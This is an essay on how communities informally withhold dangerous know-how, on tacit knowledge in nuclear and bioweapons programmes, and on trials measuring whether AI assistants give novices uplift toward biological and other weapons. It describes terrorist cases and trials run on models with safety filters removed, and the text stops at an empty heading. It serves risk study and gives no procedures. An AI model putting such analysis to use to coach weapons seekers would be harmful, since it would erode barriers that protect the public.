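# How human communities hold back dangerous know-how, and what AI assistants change

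## What communities hold back, and how to tell whether it matters

People who want to learn something dangerous, such as how to build a bomb or break into a company's network, have usually needed other people to teach them, and those people have often been unhelpful. Skilled bomb-makers and hackers are few, and they distrust strangers, mock beginners and keep quiet about their methods. Someone who hears an odd question may also call the police. Communities ordinarily behave this way whether or not a law requires it, and this has probably kept a good deal of dangerous skill from spreading. An AI assistant (a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) can answer follow-up questions and do some of a teacher's work at any hour. How much protection is lost as a result depends on how much these communities provided, which is harder to work out than it looks.

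Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver in Colorado, needed help from many people to prepare for a bombing. In August 2008 he flew with others from Newark to Peshawar, Pakistan, intending to fight for the Taliban. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Najibullah Zazi Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Use Explosives*, al-Qaeda recruited the group shortly after they arrived, trained them in Waziristan and asked them to go home and carry out suicide attacks. Zazi then received further training in explosives, took detailed notes and emailed himself a summary to have it in the United States.

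The notes were not enough. In early September 2009, from a hotel suite in Colorado, he contacted someone "on multiple occasions" for help correcting his mixtures, each time more urgently, according to court papers quoted in CBS News' *Zazi Linked to Al Qaeda's Afghan Head*. That month he also emailed an address in Pakistan to say that "the marriage is ready", which the US Department of Justice says was an agreed code meaning that the attack could go ahead. British officials had linked the address to a known al-Qaeda operative months earlier. The US National Security Agency intercepted the email, and the resulting investigation led to his arrest about two weeks later, according to the Star-Advertiser's *NYC bomb plot details settle little in NSA debate*.

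Zazi could not have got as far as he did without other people, and he was caught because he wrote to them. A patient AI assistant in that hotel suite might have changed the outcome. But Zazi had already found teachers and won their trust. We rarely hear about the people al-Qaeda's recruiters turned away, so his case doesn't show how often failing to win that trust stops someone.

### Know-how and informal barriers

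Know-how is the ability to do something, as distinct from having read how it is done. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, draws much the same line between practical know-how and the "know-what" in bomb-making manuals. Part of know-how is tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder cannot fully write down and that others pick up by practice or by watching. Zazi's nine handwritten pages held whatever his trainers could put into words and he could copy down, but he still had to ask for help.

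Many printed manuals are also bad. Levenson notes in *Ideology Alone is Not Enough* that the underground manuals of the twentieth century often contained errors or emphasized ideology over technical accuracy, leaving readers to fill the gaps. Readers also cannot ask a manual what went wrong. Levenson contrasts posting a manual online with what he calls cyber coaching, in which a person gives a learner detailed feedback and encouragement from a distance. He expects AI to let one coach handle more students and answer them faster. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, raises the possibility that chatbots could guide attacks without any human in the loop.

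An informal barrier is anything in a community's ordinary behaviour, outside law and formal secrecy, that keeps know-how from an asker or delays it. Gatekeepers are the people who can give, delay or refuse access. Formal barriers are those that governments build on purpose. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, list what states have done against nuclear terrorism: they have cut their use of sensitive materials, tightened security at facilities, passed legislation and installed detectors. Classifying documents is also a formal barrier. A professor who ignores a stranger's email is creating an informal one, and so is a neighbour who decides to call the police, though that case is a little less clear-cut because the law takes over after the call.

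Five informal barriers matter most here. Teachers are scarce, because few people have a dangerous skill and each can train only a handful of others. Clandestine groups are suspicious of newcomers and vet them, weighing the value of a recruit against the risk of admitting an informer. Beginners who ask naive questions face ridicule, and some give up. People keep silent, either by explicit agreement or out of habit. Anyone a seeker asks becomes a witness who may remember the question and report it.

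Formal models of AI risk tend not to count people who decline to teach as a separate barrier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) labels the main barrier at each stage of a biological attack as information, tacit knowledge, screening, institutions, or physical or operational difficulty. The "tacit knowledge" label presumably covers some of the people who decline to teach.

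### Multiplying the stages

Suppose that a seeker has to get through several stages in turn. The chance of success is then the product of the chances of passing each one, where each chance applies to people who have passed everything before it. Here is an example with invented numbers. A seeker has a 0.2 chance of finding a teacher, 0.3 of passing the vetting, 0.5 of enduring the ridicule, 0.1 of mastering the practice and 0.5 of going unnoticed:

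0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0015

That is 15 successes in 10,000 attempts. (Silence has no stage of its own because it works mainly by making a teacher harder to find.) If an AI assistant teaches anyone, without vetting or ridicule, and changes nothing else, the only remaining obstacles are the practice and the risk of being noticed. The chance of success becomes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, about 33 times higher.

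It cannot rise above 0.05, however friendly the assistant is, until something also makes the practice easier or the seeker less visible. Anterola and colleagues make this point about biology in terms of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Even very large uplift at the informational stages may change little if the physical stages stay very hard. They do not expect this limit to last, because laboratory automation and AI design tools are already lowering the other barriers.

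Long before chatbots, political scientists estimated the chance of a terrorist plot succeeding by multiplying the probabilities of completing each stage. John Mueller lists 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a working nuclear device. Many are social: locals wary of strangers, insiders who might talk, relatives and colleagues who notice that someone has gone missing, and team members who develop misgivings. If the group had a 50 percent chance of overcoming each barrier, which Mueller considers absurdly generous, it would succeed less than once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion.

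Numbers like these can be unreliable. Downes and Hobbs found expert estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism ranging from one in three billion, a figure they take from Mueller, to more than one in two. They conclude that such estimates mislead, and that models are better used to find out where experts disagree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look too unlikely by breaking it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes in how people use this method. They forget that someone who has passed the early stages is more likely to pass the later ones, they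 overlook alternative routes, and they assign middling probabilities so freely that a long enough list makes anything look impossible. Yudkowsky also called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case. Kaufman replied that he had already used conditional probabilities, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

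Kaufman has a point. The arithmetic is sound if the inputs are, and each of the three mistakes has a remedy.

The long-list problem mostly affects the absolute figure. The 0.0015 estimate is unreliable because splitting "masters the practice" into four steps could easily shrink it a hundredfold. The 33-fold ratio is more reliable because it is 1 divided by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, so the guesses about practice and detection cancel out.

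When a stage has several alternative routes, Anterola and colleagues treat it as passed if any one of them works, so the chance of passing is 1 minus the product of the chances of failing on each route. If a seeker has a 0.2 chance of finding a human teacher and, independently, a 0.5 chance of getting adequate teaching from an assistant, the chance of getting taught is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. That is triple the old figure, but it still leaves a 0.4 chance of failing at this stage. Allowing for several routes seems more realistic, since Levenson describes terrorist learning as a collage of different activities and sources. Real learners also get partial answers, which a pass-or-fail stage cannot represent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has the same limitation, because it treats each step of an attack as either succeeding or failing.

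Stages can also depend on one another. The worked example kept the chance of going unnoticed at 0.5 after the human teachers had gone, but Zazi's case suggests that it should change, because a seeker who writes to nobody leaves fewer messages to intercept. If it rose to 0.8, the overall chance of success would rise to 0.08, or 53 times the starting figure. The chance of going unnoticed could equally fall if the company that runs the assistant is watching.

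That leaves Yudkowsky's first mistake, about who reaches the later stages. It does the most damage to the 33-fold figure.

### Whom did the barriers stop?

The multiplication gives every seeker the same odds, but the people who put up with vetting and insults are probably not a random sample. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 seekers are determined. Of these, 30 get past the social barriers (finding a teacher, passing the vetting and enduring the ridicule), and any determined seeker who gets past has a 0.05 chance of success. The other 900 are casual. None of them get past the barriers, and each would have a 0.001 chance of success if the barriers were removed.

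| | Determined | Casual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Pass the social barriers | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Chance of success once past | 0.05 | 0.001 | |
| Expected successes with the barriers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Expected successes without them | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Removing the barriers raises expected successes from 1.5 to 5.9, about fourfold. Yet these barriers are just as strict as before, since they let through 30 people in 1,000, or 3 percent, which equals 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5. An analyst who knew only that pass rate and the success rate of those who passed would predict 50 successes without the barriers, more than eight times the expected number.

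The gap comes entirely from the people the barriers stopped. If all 900 casual seekers had been as capable as the determined ones, the analyst would have been right. If only 30 of the 1,000 had been determined, and all 30 had got past the barriers, as determined people sometimes do, removing the barriers would have raised successes only from 1.5 to about 2.5. So removing barriers with the same 3 percent pass rate can increase successes 33-fold or less than double them. Most of the increase in the table, 3.5 of the 4.4 extra successes, comes from the 70 determined people whom the barriers had shut out. They are the group to look for, but they will be hard to spot because barriers do not sort people neatly by ability. Ridicule, for example, may well drive off a gifted nineteen-year-old but not a less able person who does not mind being mocked.

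Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build this kind of variation into a model of novices, people without training in the field concerned. What varies in their model is patience. Experts estimate how much time t different novices would put into an attempt, written as a distribution f(t), and the chance p(t) that an attempt of that length succeeds. The expected harm in a year is then

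a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts and D the damage that each success does. The integral is just the average chance of success across novices with different amounts of patience. An assistant that saves time raises p(t), safeguards that waste time lower it again, and the added risk is the expected harm with the assistant minus the expected harm without it. On this view a barrier that costs a seeker three months protects nobody from a person with three years to spend. It also does little about someone who would have given up after a fortnight with or without it. It counts against the people in between.

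The model assumes a fixed number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and this one matters for informal barriers because more people may try if learning becomes less lonely and less humiliating. Another 10,000 casual seekers with a 0.001 chance each would add ten successes on average, more than the total in the table.

A dispute over biological weapons involves the same trade-off between numbers and ability. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for worrying first about people with some expertise, who are held back by a few specific gaps and will get more out of an AI system sooner. One commenter replied with a deliberately crude calculation. If one person in a million would kill millions given the chance, there are 300 such people among 300 million Americans and 0.2 among the country's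 200,000 biology PhDs. By that count, the two groups are equally dangerous if a novice has 1/1,500 of an expert's chance of success. The essay's author accepted the count but replied that experts do more damage per attempt and that some do have bad intentions, citing the people with graduate degrees who ran the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Neither side can settle this by arithmetic without knowing how many people asked and got nowhere, how able they were, and whether they found another way. Court records describe seekers who got far enough to face charges, and laboratory trials recruit volunteers who mean no harm. The trial that prompted the essay also barred all its participants from posting questions on forums or emailing anyone, so it could not measure the effect of human help or its refusal.

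## Teachers: few, slow and easily lost

Human help is hard to study in a trial, but some people who had plenty of instructions still wanted a teacher. In 2004 and 2005, three men in Ohio were preparing to fight American forces in Iraq. They collected an instruction video, a slide show and some manuals on explosives, and also found a trainer, a former special forces soldier who was secretly working for the FBI. Stenersen (2013), in *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’*, infers that the men could not absorb the material on their own. They were also poor judges of it, as one of them wanted to train new recruits with a video that was probably too advanced for any beginner.

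Much of a teacher's work is judging the material, because so much of it is wrong. Kenney told a symposium in 2010 that the bomb recipes then circulating online had "glaring errors" on page after page, according to CNS Maryland's *Terrorists find wealth of information on the web* (2010). An experienced reader may spot them, but a beginner mostly can't, and when an attempt fails he cannot tell whether the recipe, the materials or his technique was at fault. Zazi kept writing from his hotel suite because he wanted this kind of diagnosis.

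Teachers also stop students from wasting their time. José Padilla, an American member of al-Qaeda, proposed in 2001 to build a nuclear bomb from recipes he had found online. According to Stenersen, Padilla's superiors steered him towards a conventional attack, which was more likely to work, and one of them drew up the plan for him. Teachers probably also keep some beginners from giving up, since early failures seem less final to someone who has met a person who got past them.

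### Techne and metis

A knowledgeable friend could give all of that help over the telephone. Kenney's work is mainly about what nobody can teach that way, and he uses two Greek words to distinguish the two kinds of knowledge. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that someone can write down as explicit steps. It is the same everywhere, so a recruit can learn it at a camp in Waziristan, in a farmhouse outside Madrid or from an online manual. Metis is the know-how that comes from doing the thing repeatedly, and what works in one place may not work in another.

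Kenney sets out the distinction in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), drawing on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain and on interviews with militants, police and intelligence officers. He contrasts two British plots. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 had far more education than the petty criminals whose 2005 attacks on London's transport killed 56 people, including the bombers. Medical training evidently didn't make up for a lack of practical skill. However, two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan and may simply have had better teachers, which weakens the contrast as evidence about metis.

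The September 11 plot is a clearer example. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda first intended them to be pilots. But they struggled to rent an apartment in southern California, let alone learn English and finish flight school. The men who took over as pilots had lived in Germany for years before joining, and had a familiarity with Western life that no Afghan camp could have taught them.

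Metis, or practical skill, comes only with practice, which attracts attention. Kenney describes trainers who let students fire a weapon or set off a charge only on the last day of a course. This keeps the camp quieter, but the students go home with little feel for the work. Kenney thinks al-Qaeda probably made so little use of the internet for training partly because it was good for distributing techne, or technical knowledge, but poor for distributing experience.

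### What weapons laboratories could not write down

Terrorist training leaves few records, but historians of science have better ones, and they have looked for tacit knowledge where the written instructions were about as complete as they could be. In the 1930s the physicist Ernest Lawrence and his group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that other laboratories often could not build one until they hired one of Lawrence's students.

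In the best-known study of this kind, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a later generation would have to do much of the inventing again. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, without asking for classified information. A newcomer with a background in the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working alongside senior designers. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to get everything into a classified textbook.

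The history of the first bombs fits this picture fairly well. An early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, from 1942, provided for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on extra work but largely because practical problems kept proving harder than expected. The Soviet Union then received a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it. Making a copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Decades later, U.S. officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design and that Pakistan had still needed several years to make it work.

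Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a working manual from memory when Britain began its own project in 1947. It was the only early programme with substantial personal contact, yet it took five years, longer than the Soviet team, which had only paper. Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while the British one had to compete with other departments for skilled staff. The result therefore doesn't show that experienced people were useless, but we can't tell from the dates how much they helped.

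MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge such difficulties. Nearly every programme had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, which makes it hard to tell how long the design work took. Foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of the thesis. Some of the designers were campaigning against a test ban and so had a motive to stress that their judgment was irreplaceable, although colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that it mattered. Relevant skills can also come from civilian industry. Once a bomb had exploded, everyone knew that the task was possible, and that knowledge helps a good deal. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to a child who has watched an older sister learn to ride a bicycle and so does not give up after the first few falls.

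One experiment points the other way. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they succeeded. But they were trained physicists, and they produced a design on paper, which is the part of the job where tacit knowledge should matter least.

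Dennis draws what seems to me too modest a conclusion to be controversial and too useful to ignore.

He thinks a programme without tacit knowledge will probably not stop, but it will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The delay gives other people time to notice and respond.

Biology may be harder still. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) drew on the history of the American and Soviet programmes to argue that information and expertise together do not guarantee a weapon. In her clearest case, which she retells in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a Soviet institute in Russia that had developed an anthrax weapon sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and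 adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of experiments. It took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original.

These professionals had all the documents they wanted and teachers on their own side. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she adds that leading virologists at another Soviet centre spent about five years learning weapons work, even with experienced trainers.

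She also explains why this knowledge is easy to lose. Some of it is unconscious, so neither teacher nor pupil notices it passing between them. Some is spread across a team, with no member holding all of it, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A group that recruits one defector from such a team gets only the part that person knows.

One of her anecdotes deserves more suspicion. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he replied that of course they could. When she asked him to go through the job stage by stage, he thought of something else they would need to know at each stage, and he finally conceded that it was not so simple. He may have forgotten how much he knew, as experts do, or going stage by stage may have led him into Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy.

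In a review in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans raises the more damaging objection that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on the subject never defines success. He notes that the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Yet according to the book, the Soviet programme was still years away from a proper weapon. A terrorist may need much less than an army, which needs a weapon it can store, aim and rely on, so the long struggles of state programmes probably overstate what a small group would have to learn.

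### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that had money and scientists but lacked hands-on experience. According to a September 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, it had tens of thousands of followers and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited from among the brightest people in Japan. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts the failure of its biological weapons programme. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than such resources might suggest.

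*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. At the report's launch, Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Navy secretary, contrasted the cult's biological and chemical programmes, saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, the value of a teacher at the bench varies a good deal between fields, even within the same organisation.

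Philip Egert, another contributor to the 2016 roundtable, says Aum lost some of its tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, and suffered failures as a result. But he also lists causes that have little to do with teaching. Covert programmes tend to pick people for loyalty, manage them through fear and organise the work to avoid detection. Aum had all these problems at once, so we cannot tell from its failure what good teachers would have changed. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, thought American talk about how easy these weapons were to make was disinformation meant to mislead groups like his.

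### A course for beginners

Stenersen observed something rarer, an attempt to teach. On 20 April 2011, a user calling himself Adnan Shukri opened a thread on Shumukh al-Islam, a jihadist forum, for beginners who wanted to learn about explosives. He claimed to be passing on lessons from an instructor whom members called the "Professor". The lessons came as illustrated documents with video clips. Shukri set homework, answered questions publicly and in private messages, and held an exam at the end of the first part. Although members usually feared spies, they took the pair seriously.

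The course lasted a month. After two weeks Shukri announced that the Professor had lost his internet access, and Shukri carried on alone. After 21 May he disappeared as well, and the course stopped two lessons into its second part, with ten lessons posted in all. By then 58 members had written in the thread. Nine had posted more than ten comments each, and six had submitted answers to the exam.

People kept reading the thread. It had 19,198 views by 11 November, and in February 2013, nearly two years after the last lesson, it was still the forum's most viewed training thread. The view count does not show how many people read it, so the share of readers who became students is unknown. It is also unknown whether any student built anything, since the members were anonymous and Stenersen could not see their private messages. The thread does show how fragile the teaching was. Readers stayed interested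 after the only two people willing to teach had stopped, but the posted lessons did not keep the class together without anyone to answer questions.

Stenersen thinks that courses like this mainly help less dedicated people, who lack the skill or patience to do the research themselves and would otherwise never begin. Someone with enough patience and ability can already find what he needs in libraries and on the open internet. She cites Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 and reportedly taught himself from far-right literature and his own experiments, and Dhiren Barot, a British al-Qaeda member who spent months on research for a plot. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, claimed to have spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions, then two months on manufacture.

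These are the casual seekers in the earlier worked example, and her argument bears on its weakest number, their 0.001 chance of success. If patient, interactive teaching raised that to 0.005, they would account for 4.5 expected successes instead of 0.9, nearly as many as the determined group's 5.0. But there is reason to doubt it would rise that far. Breivik's account suggests that good answers might have saved him much of the first fortnight but rather less of the two months that followed. People who drop out of an online course before the exam seem unlikely to put in those two months.

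### How much is really tacit?

The need for tacit knowledge does not stop every attacker who lacks a teacher. Some have acquired it slowly, by trial and error, and carried out successful attacks. Organisations also learn from their mistakes. *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020) argues that terrorist groups often bungle a new technology at first and then learn quickly from the failure. In such cases, a teacher saves time and prevents mistakes. That can still be decisive for a lone attacker, because a single mistake may injure him or bring the police.

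People also build tacit knowledge into products. Dennis gives the example of PCR, now a standard method of copying DNA. Early on, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now it buys a machine and trains people to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept the general point and warn against simply assuming that the difficulties of the 1940s persist today. As a counterexample, they cite Iraq, which bought a great deal of advanced equipment for its nuclear programme but had still not succeeded by 1991, largely because it lacked skilled people. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back.

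Video can also teach some skills, but instruction videos have sometimes been slow to appear. Stenersen found that one insurgent technique from Iraq took more than five years to appear in a video on a jihadist forum. AI might speed this up. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using AI models to infer the unspoken rules behind experts' behaviour and explain them to novices. The method needs records of experts at work, which are presumably plentiful for ordinary trades but scarce for clandestine ones.

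Part of the disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested models in August 2025 on what it called tacit knowledge. It used multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone who had not worked in the field or tried the procedure. All the models beat a score of 63 percent, which marked the 80th percentile among experts with PhDs, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. The questions are hard, but each has an answer that fits in a sentence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to definitions of this kind because they cover only the tacit knowledge that people can put into words when asked. She has a point, but so do her critics, because if tips like these make up much of what teachers pass on, then much of that knowledge is no longer scarce.

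### What an assistant could take over

The table lists what a teacher does and how much of it an AI assistant could supply in principle, if the assistant were always available, knew the subject and did not refuse.

| What a teacher does | Could an assistant do it? |
|---|---|
| Tells a beginner where to start | Yes |
| Talks a student out of a hopeless plan | Yes, if the student describes the plan |
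| Finds errors in a manual | Largely, but a novice may not catch the assistant's own errors |
| Works out why an attempt failed | Partly, depending on what the student notices and reports |
| Encourages a student who is losing heart | Yes, whether or not the encouragement is deserved |
| Stays until the course is finished | Yes, as long as the student keeps access |
| Adjusts a method to local conditions | Partly, and the student must still test the result |
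| Demonstrates a physical skill and guides the student's hands | Only by description, pictures or video |
| Provides a place, materials and supervised practice | No |
| Brings the skills of a whole team | It can offer the team's knowledge, but not its labour |

By this measure, Shukri's students would have lost very little if an AI assistant had replaced him, because he taught them only through text on a screen. The staff at Stepnogorsk would have lost a great deal if an assistant had replaced their teachers.

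Diagnosis is the hardest entry to settle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and notes that newer systems can advise in real time over video and audio. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice cannot tell good advice from bad and may lack the skill to carry out even perfect advice. Both can be true if an assistant is better than most experts at finding the fault in an accurate account of what went wrong, but a beginner leaves out the important detail because they don't know what matters.

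## Can an AI assistant stand in for the teacher? Trials with novices

Several research groups have compared novices given an AI assistant with novices who had only the internet. Most of these trials concern biology. Novices with an assistant have done much better on problems they could solve at a computer, but only a little better, if at all, at a laboratory bench. However, the one large laboratory trial dates from the summer of 2025, and AI models have improved a good deal since.

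The internet-only group shows how far a beginner could have got without an assistant. None of the trials had a third group with a human teacher, so they can show whether an assistant is better than no teacher, but not whether it is as good as one.

### Plans on paper

The first controlled studies only asked people to write plans. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, with each person allowed up to 80 hours over seven weeks (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Some teams had only the internet, while others also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference in viability between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026)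 gives the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND saw would still turn up about 64 times in 100.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a similar study with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The study found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" over the internet alone, too small to be conclusive. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, so any real benefit may have gone mainly to people who already knew the field.

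Both studies used models that are very weak by today's standards, and even at the time their results were less conclusive than some readers assumed. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the studies' limitations made them more useful for designing better research than for settling the question. With only 15 teams, for example, much of the result depends on who is in each one. RAND's teams also used public models, which sometimes refused to help.

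Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, removed that last problem in its own trials. It gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet access or the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards. In early 2025 the people with Claude wrote somewhat better plans, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that results from later trials helped persuade the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025. The paper also criticizes earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with only eight to ten participants. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants, this time biologists with PhDs. Those with a model scored an average of 0.64 on Anthropic's scale, compared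 with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but again no plan was fully viable.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study for Amazon, published in July 2026. It had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with a search engine, some with an unreleased AI model, and some with a search engine on the first day and then revised their work with the model on the second. Graders did not know who had used the model.

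Amazon's researchers decided in advance to count an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. (After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the thresholds on a retest.) Yet in 19 percent of the biology cases, graders thought the model's teaching matched that of an experienced instructor with a PhD. Good instruction evidently did not lead to much better plans. Perhaps the novices failed to use it, or the internet group found enough without it. The plans may also have improved moderately without the study detecting it, since each biology group had only about 45 people.

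Nobody carries out the plans in any of these studies, because doing so would be unsafe. The scores are therefore experts' guesses about what would have happened.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers can test laboratory skill directly if they use harmless materials. Los Alamos National Laboratory tried this with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Those who used an OpenAI model did slightly better than those who used only the internet, but ten people are too few to show much.

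The main evidence comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions from late June to late August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that does not cause disease. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked.

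Seventy-six people had only the internet. The other 77 also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with an assistant did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6 percent). The assistant seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 69 percent of its users succeeded and 55 percent of the others did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who came to nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference was significant. People with an assistant also learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

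The assistants look more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the assistant group than of the comparison group completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA. Many novices never start a procedure because they can't work out what they need, and an assistant seems to get more of them past that point. Some of them might have finished if they'd had more than eight weeks.

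Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with an assistant came to think it was less helpful, while people without one became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the assistant group, 40 percent never uploaded a picture for a model to analyze, whereas a teacher beside them would have looked at their work without being asked.

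### What nine successes can show

A null result means that a study found no clear difference, which does not prove that there is none. Here, nine people in total finished the central tasks, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with an assistant that cuts a novice's chances by about three-quarters and with one that multiplies them by about 2.6.

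Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They sized the trial on the assumption that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the assistant group would finish. Outside forecasts were also too high. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts from this survey of 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the assistant group.

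With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if an assistant doubled a novice's odds of finishing, raising a 6.6 percent chance to about 12 percent, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only about 36 percent of the time. If the assistant tripled the odds, raising the chance to about 17 percent, the trial would detect the effect 73 percent of the time. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as theirs had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling.

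The result is still evidence against a very large effect. If the forecasters had been right, about 21 people with an assistant would have finished, but only four did. So the models of mid-2025 did not turn a large share of beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that an assistant raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves a little less weight than the planned one. The gains also don't multiply from task to task, as they do in the worked example at the start. Three successive 1.4-fold gains would come to nearly threefold, but the model's estimate for the three central tasks together is only 1.3-fold.

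### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

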